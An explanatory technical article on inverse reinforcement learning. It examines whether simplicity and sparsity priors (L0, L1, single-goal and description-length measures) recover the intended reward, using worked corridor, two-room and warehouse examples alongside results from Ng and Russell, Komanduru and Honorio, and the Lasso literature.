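# Do simplicity and sparsity priors over reward functions pick the intended reward?

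## Why many rewards fit the same behavior, and what counts as the simplest

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and a reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. Normally a designer writes the reward function and the agent learns the behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

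Many reward functions can explain the same behavior. An algorithm that has to return one of them needs a rule for choosing, and a common rule is to take the simplest. "Simplest" can be defined in several ways, which sometimes pick different rewards. The simplest candidate also may not be the one that the designer or the demonstrator had in mind.

### A corridor with four squares

As an example, an agent stands in square 1 of a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent's *state* is the square it occupies. It has two *actions*, left and right, and going left in square 1 leaves it where it is. A *transition* is one step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and for now every move succeeds. Square 4 is a *terminal* state, which means that entering it ends the episode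 and no reward follows. The reward function gives 1 for the step into square 4 and 0 for every other step.

Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. In this example, γ = 0.9. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The best policy in the corridor is to go right everywhere, which gives square 3 a value of 1, square 2 a value of 0.9 and square 1 a value of 0.81. The states, actions, dynamics, reward and discount together are called a *Markov decision process*.

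An observer who cannot see the agent's reward watches it walk right three times and wants to infer that reward. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inference needs a behavioral model, meaning an assumption about how the agent gets from its reward to its actions. For example, the observer might assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that it does so most of the time. Biologists have used IRL to understand animals, and engineers use it for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. Even putting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a nontrivial reward function, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

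Even a correct behavioral model does not identify a unique reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed because several reward functions may lead to the same best policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits the walk down the corridor because it makes every policy optimal. A reward for pressing "right" also fits.

### Changes to a reward that leave the best behavior alone

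Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, so the best policy stays best. But the scale does affect the behavior of an agent that makes random mistakes, because such an agent errs less often when more is at stake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists what remains unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data of various kinds, and the scale is not on the list when the demonstrator is noisy in a known way.

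Adding the same constant c to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best if the interaction never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy. If episodes can end, it may change the best behavior. Suppose we add 0.2 to every reward in the corridor. From square 3, finishing now gives a return of 1.2, while pacing up and down forever gives 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent never finishes. The switch happens at a constant of 1/9. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes the general pattern: a large enough bonus per step makes the agent prolong the episode, and a large enough penalty makes it end the episode as fast as possible, whatever the original task was.

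*Potential shaping* is the most important of these changes for IRL. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), then γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). Each positive term cancels against the negative term of the next step. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did, so the ranking of policies cannot change. If an episode ends, the last positive term has no successor to cancel it, and for this reason Φ has to be zero at terminal states.

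Designers began using shaping to give learning agents hints along the way, but such hints can produce unintended behavior. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. A potential prevents this, because the agent loses as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving toward it. The paper behind the slides, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, potential differences are the only additions that are safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other addition can make a suboptimal policy look optimal.

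For the corridor, we can set each square's potential to its value under the best policy, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the successive squares and 0 for the terminal square. The rewards are then as follows.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, left, stays in 1 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 1, right, to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, left, to 1 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 2, right, to 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, left, to 2 | 0 | −0.19 |
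| 3, right, to 4 | 1 | 0 |

The reward functions in the two columns rank all policies identically, even though one rewards reaching a goal and the other penalizes every wrong turn and gives no positive reward.

Shaping also explains what went wrong with the added constant. De Asis and colleagues show that a constant shift is shaping with a constant potential, except on the step that ends the episode, where the potential has to drop to zero. A shift of 0.2 on ordinary steps therefore requires a shift of 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2 on the last one. With that correction, finishing from square 3 gives a return of 3 and pacing forever gives a return of 2, so the difference is 1, the same as under the original reward.

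The remaining transformation requires some randomness in the environment. Suppose square 2 is slippery, so that "right" leads to square 3 with probability 0.8 and leaves the agent in square 2 with probability 0.2. The agent now gets a reward of −1 for each slip and 0.25 for each successful step. The expected reward for choosing "right" is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0, the same as under the original reward, so an agent that maximizes expected reward will behave the same. Skalse and colleagues call this transformation S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible successor states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed.

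The class of equivalent rewards is even wider in a single fixed environment. It includes every reward that makes the same actions optimal, however that reward ranks the suboptimal policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observation of an optimal policy cannot narrow the class further.

### What survives a change of environment

Rescaling a reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal behavior under any dynamics and any discount. Shaping also preserves it under any dynamics, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) stress in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, because the shaping terms cancel along a path however likely that path is. But shaping may not preserve it when the discount changes, since γ appears in the formula. For example, suppose a more patient agent, with γ = 0.95, receives the corrected constant above (0.2 per ordinary step and 2 extra at the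 end). It still gets 3 for finishing from square 3, but it now gets 0.2/0.05 = 4 for pacing forever, so it prefers to pace.

Redistributing the reward no longer preserves the agent's best behavior once the dynamics change. Suppose ice forms on square 2, so that "right" slips nine times in ten. Under the original reward, the agent should keep trying, because the goal is still worth reaching. Under the redistributed reward, each attempt now yields an average reward of −0.875, and the agent does better to turn back and stand against the wall in square 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: for any choice of expected rewards in the new environment, covering every state and action whose dynamics have changed, some redistribution of the true reward produces exactly those values and is indistinguishable from the true reward in the old environment. The theorem applies to reward functions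 that depend on the successor state, since a reward that depends only on the state and action leaves nothing to redistribute between successor states.

Even with that restriction, many rewards fit the same behavior. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an agent that receives a bonus for randomness and so takes every action with some probability, which tells an observer more than an optimal agent's behavior would. The paper assumes that the observer knows this policy perfectly and shows that, for any choice of value function v, exactly one reward function produces the policy and has v as its value function. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves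 n numbers undetermined. The corridor, without its terminal square, has six rewards, so three are undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to far more general state spaces, showing that under fixed dynamics, behavior determines the reward only up to shaping and changes on parts of the environment that the demonstrator never visits.

An experimenter who can change the environment can remove some of the ambiguity by collecting more varied data. Cao and colleagues show that watching the same agent under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can fix the reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this with an algorithm that chooses the environment for the next demonstration. It reached equally transferable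 rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. When all the demonstrations come from a single environment, the choice among the rewards that fit has to rest on something other than the data.

### Four measures of simplicity

The *L0 count* is the number of nonzero entries in a reward function or in its list of weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as speed or distance from the curb, the L0 count of the weights is the number of features that affect the reward. A reward with a low L0 count is *sparse*.

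The *L1 norm* is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Researchers often use it in place of the L0 count because the count jumps when an entry reaches zero, and gradient-based optimization cannot work with jumps. Another reason, as Jenner and Gleave note, is that noise makes a learned reward seldom exactly zero anywhere.

The L0 count and the L1 norm can disagree about which reward is simpler, as the table above shows. The original corridor reward has an L0 count of 1 and an L1 norm of 1. The shaped reward has a count of 3 and a norm of 0.081 + 0.171 + 0.19 = 0.442. The original reward is therefore simpler by the count but the shaped reward is simpler by the norm, and the agent's behavior can't settle which measure to use. Multiplying the whole reward by a small number also shrinks the norm without changing the count, so comparisons by L1 norm mean little until the scale is fixed.

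A third sense of "simple" is that the agent has a *single goal*, so the reward consists of reaching one state, or one of a short list of candidate states. This overlaps with sparsity but is not the same. For example, a goal square in the middle of an open grid has four neighbors, so a table of transitions needs at least four nonzero entries to express it. Unlike a count or a norm, which ranks all rewards from simple to complex, the single-goal assumption allows some rewards and assigns the rest zero probability.

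*Description length* is the length of the shortest program or formula that specifies the reward function in a given language. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, this is the reward's Kolmogorov complexity. Description length and sparsity can rank rewards very differently. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a reward that gives 1 on every square whose row and column numbers add up to an even number has 5,000 nonzero entries but a one-line description. A reward that gives 1 on twenty squares scattered at random is much sparser, but it takes about 205 bits just to specify the squares. Description length also depends on the language, since goals involving kitchens are shorter to describe in a language with a built-in word for "kitchen". Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for huge objects but can easily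 exceed the differences between small ones.

### What a prior can and cannot do

A preference for simple rewards is a *prior*, a judgment about which rewards are more probable before any data come in. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two reward functions after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the data's probabilities under each function. Suppose one reward starts out a thousand times as probable as another. If each new observation is twice as probable under the less likely reward, ten observations erase the lead, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But if every observation is equally probable under both rewards, the odds stay at a thousand to one however many observations there are.

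So as demonstrations accumulate, the prior has less influence on the choice between rewards that predict different behavior, but its influence on the choice between rewards that predict the same behavior never fades. Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution in which every compatible reward that the prior allows keeps its share. But Gleave and Toyer report that it has been hard to scale beyond small problems, and most methods return a single reward function. Many of those are not described in terms of priors and minimize a misfit to the data plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty plays the same mathematical role as a prior, because it decides between rewards that fit the data equally well. New demonstrations from the same environment cannot reveal a bad choice within an equivalence class, because the wrong reward predicts them just as well.

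### What "intended" means, and when it matters

The intended reward is the reward function that the designer or demonstrator had in mind. It is well defined when a researcher writes a reward, trains an agent on it and then tries to recover it from the agent's behavior. It is less clear for human demonstrators. Someone driving to work probably has no numerical reward function in mind, so the most one can hope for is a reward that agrees with the driver's own judgment in new situations.

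This ambiguity often doesn't matter. Skalse argues that any reward that helps with imitation is good enough if the aim is to imitate, but that learning what the demonstrator wants requires a reward that captures their actual intentions. Cao and colleagues observe that predicting what people will do after their circumstances change also requires knowing their actual rewards. The icy square example shows how badly an equivalent reward can perform.

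Equivalent rewards rank policies the same way, but an agent that plans imperfectly may behave differently under each because it may fail to find the best policy. Suppose an agent in the corridor looks only one step ahead. In square 1, the original reward is 0 for moving left or right, so the agent has no reason to move. The shaped reward is −0.081 for moving left and 0 for moving right, so the agent moves right, toward the goal. Jenner and Gleave list this as a limitation of treating shaped rewards as interchangeable, since shaping can make the learning problem easier or harder.

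The choice among these alternatives also matters to people who inspect a reward for mistakes before deployment. A designer can check "1 for entering square 4" at a glance, but would need some work to recognize that the list of fines describes the same task. In a grid with thousands of transitions, few readers would manage it.

Finally, designers combine rewards. Suppose someone paints square 2 and adds a penalty of 0.5 for stepping into it. Under the original reward, walking from square 1 to the goal is now worth 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the agent still goes. Halving the original reward doesn't change behavior when that reward is used alone, but here it makes the walk worth 0.405 − 0.5 = −0.095, so the agent stays where it is. Under the shaped reward, walking is worth −0.5 and standing at the wall forever is worth −0.81, so the agent walks, with the same gap of 0.31. Shaping therefore still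 preserves behavior when another reward is added, but the scale of an inferred reward determines how large a penalty the agent will accept to reach the goal, and that scale can't be determined from an optimal demonstrator's behavior.

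## An L1 penalty in the first inverse reinforcement learning algorithms

One of the first IRL algorithms included a preference for sparse rewards. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. Because far too many rewards do, they proposed choosing one by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Their program favors rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives, and it penalizes the sum of the rewards' absolute values (an L1 penalty).

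### The rewards that fit

Ng and Russell attach rewards to states, so with n states the reward is a list R of n numbers, and the agent collects R(s) for every step it spends in state s. The observer knows the dynamics and the whole policy. The notation uses a₁ for the policy's action in every state, even if the actual action differs between states. P_a1 is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and P_a is the corresponding table for another action a.

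The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. In matrix form, V = R + γP_a1 V, which gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if a₁ leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. So the condition on the reward is

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

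in every row, for every action a other than a₁. With k actions, that makes n(k − 1) linear inequalities.

The all-zero reward satisfies all of these inequalities, whatever the agent did. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that any constant reward does too. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward but still admits rewards arbitrarily close to it, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the original paper. Also, if two rewards satisfy the inequalities, so does their sum. For example, if "the agent likes A" and "the agent dislikes B" both explain what the agent did, then so does "the agent likes A and dislikes B".

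### Margin, penalty and bound

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell look at the *margin* in each state, which is the gap between the expected next-state value of the observed action and that of the next-best action. Their program is

maximize (sum of the margins over all states) − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm, and λ is a number that the user sets.

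The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the intuition behind both terms. A useful reward should clearly separate the observed policy from other policies, and smaller rewards are supposed to be simpler, much as small coefficients are in ordinary statistical fitting. The L1 norm encourages a reward that is nonzero in only a few states. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the two criteria as choices that let the optimization program have a unique solution.

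Using the margin also means assuming that the agent's alternatives were much worse than what it did, which can be false for ordinary rewards. On an open grid with a goal in the far corner, for example, going up and going right are often equally good. In squares where they are, the true reward has a margin of zero, and a reward that makes the demonstrated route strictly better gets a higher score. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, had more success summing the gaps to all the other actions, because using the gap to the next-best action may fail when several policies are optimal.

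The bound R_max is there because both terms of the objective scale with R. Doubling every reward doubles the margins and the penalty, so the score doubles too. If some reward has a positive score, then without a bound we could keep scaling it up, and the program would have no best answer. With the bound, the program scales the reward up until at least one entry reaches R_max. If λ is so large that no reward has a positive score, the best score is zero, and the all-zero reward attains it.

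λ therefore has a critical value, equal to the largest margin obtainable per unit of L1 norm. The program returns a zero reward when λ is above this value and a reward as large as the bound permits when λ is below it. Vaidyanath calls the critical value a phase transition and reports Ng and Russell's recommendation to set λ just below it, where the reward should be the simplest that isn't zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that the transition exists and automate the search for it by bisection. They solve the program with λ halfway between two limits, lower the upper limit to that λ if the answer is zero, raise the lower limit to it if not, and repeat.

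They also show that R_max doesn't affect which entries are nonzero. This makes its value easy to choose, but it also means that the user's choice sets the size of the returned reward.

### What a rising penalty does in the corridor

The four-square corridor is small enough to solve by hand. Let square 4 now be *absorbing*, meaning that the agent stays there forever and collects R(4) at every step. As before, γ = 0.9 and the agent walks right. Set R_max to 1. The values are

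V(4) = 10R(4)

V(3) = R(3) + 9R(4)

V(2) = R(2) + 0.9R(3) + 8.1R(4)

V(1) = R(1) + 0.9R(2) + 0.81R(3) + 7.29R(4)

In square 1, going right leads to square 2 and going left leads back to square 1, so the margin is V(2) − V(1). In squares 2 and 3 it is V(3) − V(1) and V(4) − V(2). In square 4 both actions do the same thing and the margin is zero. The sum is V(3) + V(4) − 2V(1), or

−2R(1) − 1.8R(2) − 0.62R(3) + 4.42R(4).

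Each square thus has a coefficient, and the penalty subtracts λ times the absolute value of the square's reward. If the coefficient is larger than λ in absolute value, the reward at that square goes to the bound; otherwise it is zero.

| λ | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) | R(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.62 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.62 to 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 4.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
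| above 4.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small λ, the program assigns a negative reward to every square before the goal. As λ rises, these negative rewards become zero one by one, and for any λ between 2 and 4.42 only a reward of 1 at square 4 remains. If the designer meant "get to square 4", following the advice to choose λ just below the critical value recovers the intended reward.

Suppose the demonstrator also mildly disliked square 2, with a reward of −0.5, but walked through it because there was no other way to the goal. No value of λ gives a reward function that penalizes square 2 but not square 1, because square 1 has the largest coefficient and its reward is always the last of the three to become zero as λ increases. The coefficients depend on the dynamics, the discount and the observed policy. They measure how much a reward at each square would widen the margins, not whether the demonstrator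 cares about that square.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell's first experiment used a 5 by 5 grid. According to Shaz-5's online re-implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for an absorbing square in the upper right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The original figures, which The Gradient reproduces, show that the true reward was nonzero in a single state and that the estimated reward became simpler as λ increased. The re-implementation also obtained a reward close to the true one.

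This is the same pattern as in the corridor table, and it is somewhat encouraging. However, the true reward in this experiment was about as sparse as a reward can be, which gives an advantage to a method that favors sparse rewards. The result is therefore little evidence of how the method would do with a demonstrator who has several mild likes and dislikes.

The second experiment was mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Position and speed are continuous here, so nobody can list a reward for each state. For such problems Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state. They check the optimality condition only on a sample of states, and since the weighted sum may not be able to express a reward that fits everywhere, they no longer forbid violations but count them double. Lecture slides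 from Brown University (2024) describe the weights as subject to a bound on their size. The penalty on individual states' rewards has no place in this version, so mountain car tests the margin more than it tests the preference for sparsity. (Penalizing the weights would be a preference for few features, which is another matter.)

Zhu and colleagues ran the tabular program on a larger 16-by-16 grid, with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. They set λ to 2 and the bound to 100. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards was 0.85. A score of 1 would mean the two were identical up to scale, and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the demonstrated policy in 94% of squares.

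The second figure is probably below 100% because the program requires the demonstrated policy to be optimal but allows ties. In the remaining squares, some other action is presumably just as good as the demonstrated one under the recovered reward, and the planner happened to pick it. So even on the behavior it was fitted to, a reward can satisfy every constraint and still allow the agent to act differently from the demonstrator.

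In Zhu and colleagues' other experiment, an agent chases a reward around a grid of 48 by 48 squares, and each time the agent collects it, the reward jumps to a random new square. A single fixed reward can't explain this behavior, and the original program would tend to return zero. They therefore cut the trajectory of 2,022 actions at the 48 known moments when the reward moved, and imposed the optimality condition only on the states visited within each piece. The estimated location matched the true one in every piece. But they took the state with the largest estimated reward as the location, so the match depended partly on already knowing that exactly one square was rewarded.

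### When the agent chooses A over B

This illustrative example does not come from Ng and Russell. An agent in a start state can go to room A or room B, and both rooms are absorbing. It goes to A. As before, γ = 0.9 and every reward lies between −1 and 1.

Staying in A forever is worth R(A)/(1 − 0.9) = 10R(A), and staying in B is worth 10R(B). The only state in which the choice of action matters is the start state, where the margin is 10R(A) − 10R(B). The program therefore maximizes

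10R(A) − 10R(B) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(start)|).

A unit of reward at A adds 10 to the margin and costs λ. A unit of negative reward at B also adds 10 and also costs λ. If λ is below 10, both are worth buying, and the program returns +1 at A and −1 at B. If λ is above 10, neither is, and it returns zero everywhere. (A reward at the start state adds nothing, so it is zero for any positive λ.)

The natural description of the agent's behavior is probably "A is the goal", a reward of +1 at A and 0 elsewhere. This reward scores 10 − λ. The reward with both entries, +1 at A and −1 at B, scores 20 − 2λ, so it scores higher whenever the goal reward's score is positive. At λ = 10, both score zero, as does every other combination of a reward between 0 and 1 at A and a reward between −1 and 0 at B. No value of λ singles out "A is the goal", because the penalty is the same for +1 at A as for −1 at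 B.

The L0 count wouldn't distinguish "A is the goal" from "B is to be avoided" either, because each reward has one nonzero entry.

When the options change, the program's reward can lead the agent to the wrong room, whether the demonstrator only wanted to reach A or only wanted to avoid B. Suppose the demonstrator only wanted to reach A, and the agent must choose between B and a third room, C, where the reward is −0.5 per step, so that staying there forever is worth −5. The agent should choose B, which is worth 0 to this demonstrator. But the program's reward makes B worth −10, so the agent chooses C. Now suppose the demonstrator only wanted to avoid B, the reward in C is 0.5 per step, and the agent must choose between A and C. The agent should choose C, which is worth 5 to this demonstrator, over A, which is worth 0. But the program's reward makes A worth 10, so the agent chooses A.

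The program can be made to return "A is the goal" by forbidding negative rewards. A reward at B could then only reduce the margin, so the program would set it to zero and return +1 at A for any λ below 10. Zhu and colleagues mention this restriction as an option for users who know in advance that the reward is nonnegative, and the code they supply for tuning λ automatically includes it. The L1 penalty could not settle the choice, so the answer depends on this further assumption about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator was avoiding B, the restriction guarantees a wrong answer.

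The critical λ of 10 in this example is 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 it would be 100. A penalty that reduces the reward to zero in one problem may barely affect it in another, even when the agent faces the same two rooms and makes the same choice. The value of λ therefore does not measure how strongly simplicity is preferred across problems.

### Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee

An observer rarely knows the transition probabilities and has to estimate them from data. A reward that makes the observed policy optimal under the estimated probabilities may not make it optimal under the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio try to rule this out, and the L1 norm helps them do so.

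Their program turns Ng and Russell's around. It looks for the reward with the smallest L1 norm whose margin over every other action, in every state, is at least 1 under the estimated probabilities:

minimize ‖R‖₁ subject to (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 1

in every row and for every other action. The all-zero reward fails this test, since its margins are zero, so no upper bound on R and no λ are necessary. The number 1 fixes the scale from below. Replacing it with 2 would double the returned reward and change nothing else.

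The guarantee assumes that some reward makes the observed policy strictly best everywhere. Specifically, for some β above zero, there must be a reward with an L1 norm of 1 whose margins are all at least β under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio call this β-strict separability. Let ε be the largest error in any coefficient of the inequalities. The argument has three steps.

The separating reward still has margins of at least β − ε under the estimated probabilities. Dividing it by β − ε raises its margins to at least 1, so the rescaled reward satisfies the constraints and has norm 1/(β − ε). The program's solution has the smallest norm of any reward that satisfies the constraints, so its norm is at most 1/(β − ε). Replacing the estimated probabilities with the true ones changes each of the solution's margins by at most ε times its norm. Its true margins are therefore at least 1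 − ε/(β − ε), which is nonnegative whenever ε is at most β/2.

In this proof, a small L1 norm is useful because it limits how much the reward can magnify errors in the estimated probabilities. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator has simple preferences.

The remaining step is to find how many samples make ε small enough. In the conference version, Komanduru and Honorio show that on the order of (d²/β²) log(nk) samples suffice, where n is the number of states and d is the largest number of states that any action can lead to from a single state. An earlier version had n² in place of d², which is much worse in a problem like a grid, where each move leads to only a few neighbors. Halving β quadruples the requirement, and as β approaches zero the requirement grows without limit, because the slightest error can make the observed policy suboptimal. The formula also omits a factor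 of 1/α, where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. Since α is at most 1/n, the requirement grows with the size of the problem.

They generated thirty random decision processes with 5 states and 5 actions, and thirty with 7 states and 7 actions, all with a discount factor of 0.1 and a β of about 0.0032. They estimated the transition probabilities from varying numbers of samples, computed a reward, and checked whether the designated policy was optimal for it under the true probabilities. Given enough samples, their program succeeded in almost 100% of trials. Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often, as did three other methods, including Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior, the probabilistic counterpart of an L1 penalty. Ng and Russell's program may have done worse because it maximizes the sum of the margins, which can leave some of them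 at zero, where a small error is enough to make them negative.

These experiments don't measure whether a method finds the intended reward, because there was none. Komanduru and Honorio designated a policy in each random process without specifying a reward it was meant to optimize. The success rate is how often that policy is optimal under the returned reward, which is also what the theorem guarantees.

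The corridor shows that the two aims can lead to different rewards. This calculation uses the true transition probabilities, so there is no estimation error, and omits the constraint for square 4, where both actions do the same thing and no reward could produce a margin of 1. (Komanduru and Honorio's assumptions exclude absorbing states for this reason, so they also exclude Ng and Russell's gridworld.) A reward at square 4 alone has to be about 1.235 to give every remaining state a margin of 1, so its L1 norm is also about 1.235. But the program finds a reward with a norm of only 1.10, with −0.574 at square 1 and 0.526 at square 4.

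Walking right is optimal under this reward. But the reward has two nonzero entries when one would be enough, so minimizing the L1 norm found neither the sparsest reward nor the intended one. The penalty at square 1 is there because it makes square 2 more valuable than square 1 while adding slightly less to the L1 norm than raising the reward at the goal would. If someone later blocked the way to square 4, an agent trained on this reward would still hurry out of square 1, which the demonstrator had no reason to do.

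In the choice between A and B, again leaving out the absorbing rooms, the program requires R(A) − R(B) to be at least 0.1. A reward of 0.1 at A, −0.1 at B, or 0.05 at A with −0.05 at B satisfies this with an L1 norm of 0.1. All three are optimal, so which one the user gets depends on the solver.

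## Choosing a few features in linear reward models

When a problem has too many states to list a reward for each, as in mountain car, the usual approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of k features of the state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + ... + w_kφ_k(s)

The algorithm then has to find only k weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers. An L1 penalty on the weights favors rewards that depend on few features, unlike Ng and Russell's penalty on the rewards of individual states.

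In a linear reward model, the value of a policy is w·μ, where w lists the feature weights and μ lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same totals earn the same reward under any weights, so an algorithm can imitate the demonstrator by matching its totals. But matching them does not determine the weights, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out in reviewing a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. The weights matter when the environment changes and the agent can no longer reproduce the old totals.

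### How an L1 penalty sets weights to zero

Suppose a model has a single weight w whose best fit to the data is a, and the misfit is ½(w − a)². We add a penalty of λ|w|. Moving w from zero toward a reduces the misfit at an initial rate of |a| and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If |a| is below λ, the penalty would rise faster than the misfit falls, so w stays at exactly zero. If |a| is above λ, w moves toward a and stops λ short of it.

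A squared penalty, ½λw², is almost flat near zero, so the best weight, a/(1 + λ), is nonzero unless a = 0. With a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty gives a weight of 0 and the squared penalty gives 0.2.

Statisticians call L1-penalized regression the Lasso. Tibshirani introduced it in 1996 with a limit on the L1 norm instead of a penalty, and *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) notes that the two forms are equivalent for some value of λ. With two weights, w₁ and w₂, the limit |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ t defines a diamond with its corners on the axes. Pairs of weights that fit the data equally well form ellipses around the best-fitting pair. The solution is the point where an expanding ellipse first touches the diamond. Because the corners stick out, this point is often a corner, where one of the weights is zero. A limit on the sum of squares defines a circle, which has no corners,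 so contact exactly on an axis would be a coincidence.

The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. If the features are uncorrelated and λ is 0.5, best-fitting weights of 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now three times the second instead of twice, so the reward makes the wrong trade-off even though it has the right features. A common fix is to use the penalty only to select the features, then re-estimate their weights without it.

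### When the selected features are the right ones

For ordinary regression, statisticians have worked out when the Lasso achieves *support recovery*, meaning that it picks exactly the features whose true weights are nonzero. The true weights have to be sparse, the nonzero ones have to be large enough to stand out from the noise, and λ has to suit the noise level. No relevant feature can be a weighted sum of the other relevant features.

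The most troublesome condition is that the irrelevant features must not be too predictable from the relevant ones. One can check this by predicting each irrelevant feature from the relevant features by least squares and adding up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the sum is safely below 1 for every irrelevant feature, the Lasso can exclude them all. A somewhat weaker condition, which takes the signs of the true weights into account, is also enough. Under such a condition, the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate features, so starting with thousands of them is feasible.

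A simpler but stricter test uses the *coherence* of the features, which is the largest absolute correlation between any two of them. If s features are relevant and there is no noise, a coherence below 1/(2s − 1) guarantees the right selection. For three relevant features, the limit is 0.2. A competent driver's speed, lane and following distance are probably much more strongly correlated than that.

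Skilled demonstrations tend to break these conditions because a skilled demonstrator visits few states. In an example from the benchmark in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a good predictor of having reached the goal. A clumsier agent that sometimes stopped in the wrong place would provide better data.

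### Parcels and labels

In an invented example, a warehouse robot learns its reward from a demonstrator who wants parcels delivered and values each at 1. The features include the number of parcels delivered and the number of labels scanned. Every parcel carries two labels, so the label feature is twice the parcel feature in everything the demonstrator did and everything it could have done instead.

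With weight w₁ on parcels and w₂ on labels, delivering a parcel earns w₁ + 2w₂. We can therefore learn at most from the demonstrations that w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. (We can ignore the shrinkage by taking λ to be very small.) A weight of 1 on parcels and a weight of 0.5 on labels each satisfy this equation alone, with L1 norms of 1 and 0.5 respectively. Mixtures of the two have norms in between, so the penalty selects labels.

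If the warehouse instead records labels in tens, a parcel adds 0.2 to the label feature, and the equation becomes w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 1.

| Unit for labels | Weight if only parcels count | Weight if only labels count | Feature with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 1 | 0.5 | Labels |
| Tens of labels | 1 | 5 | Parcels |

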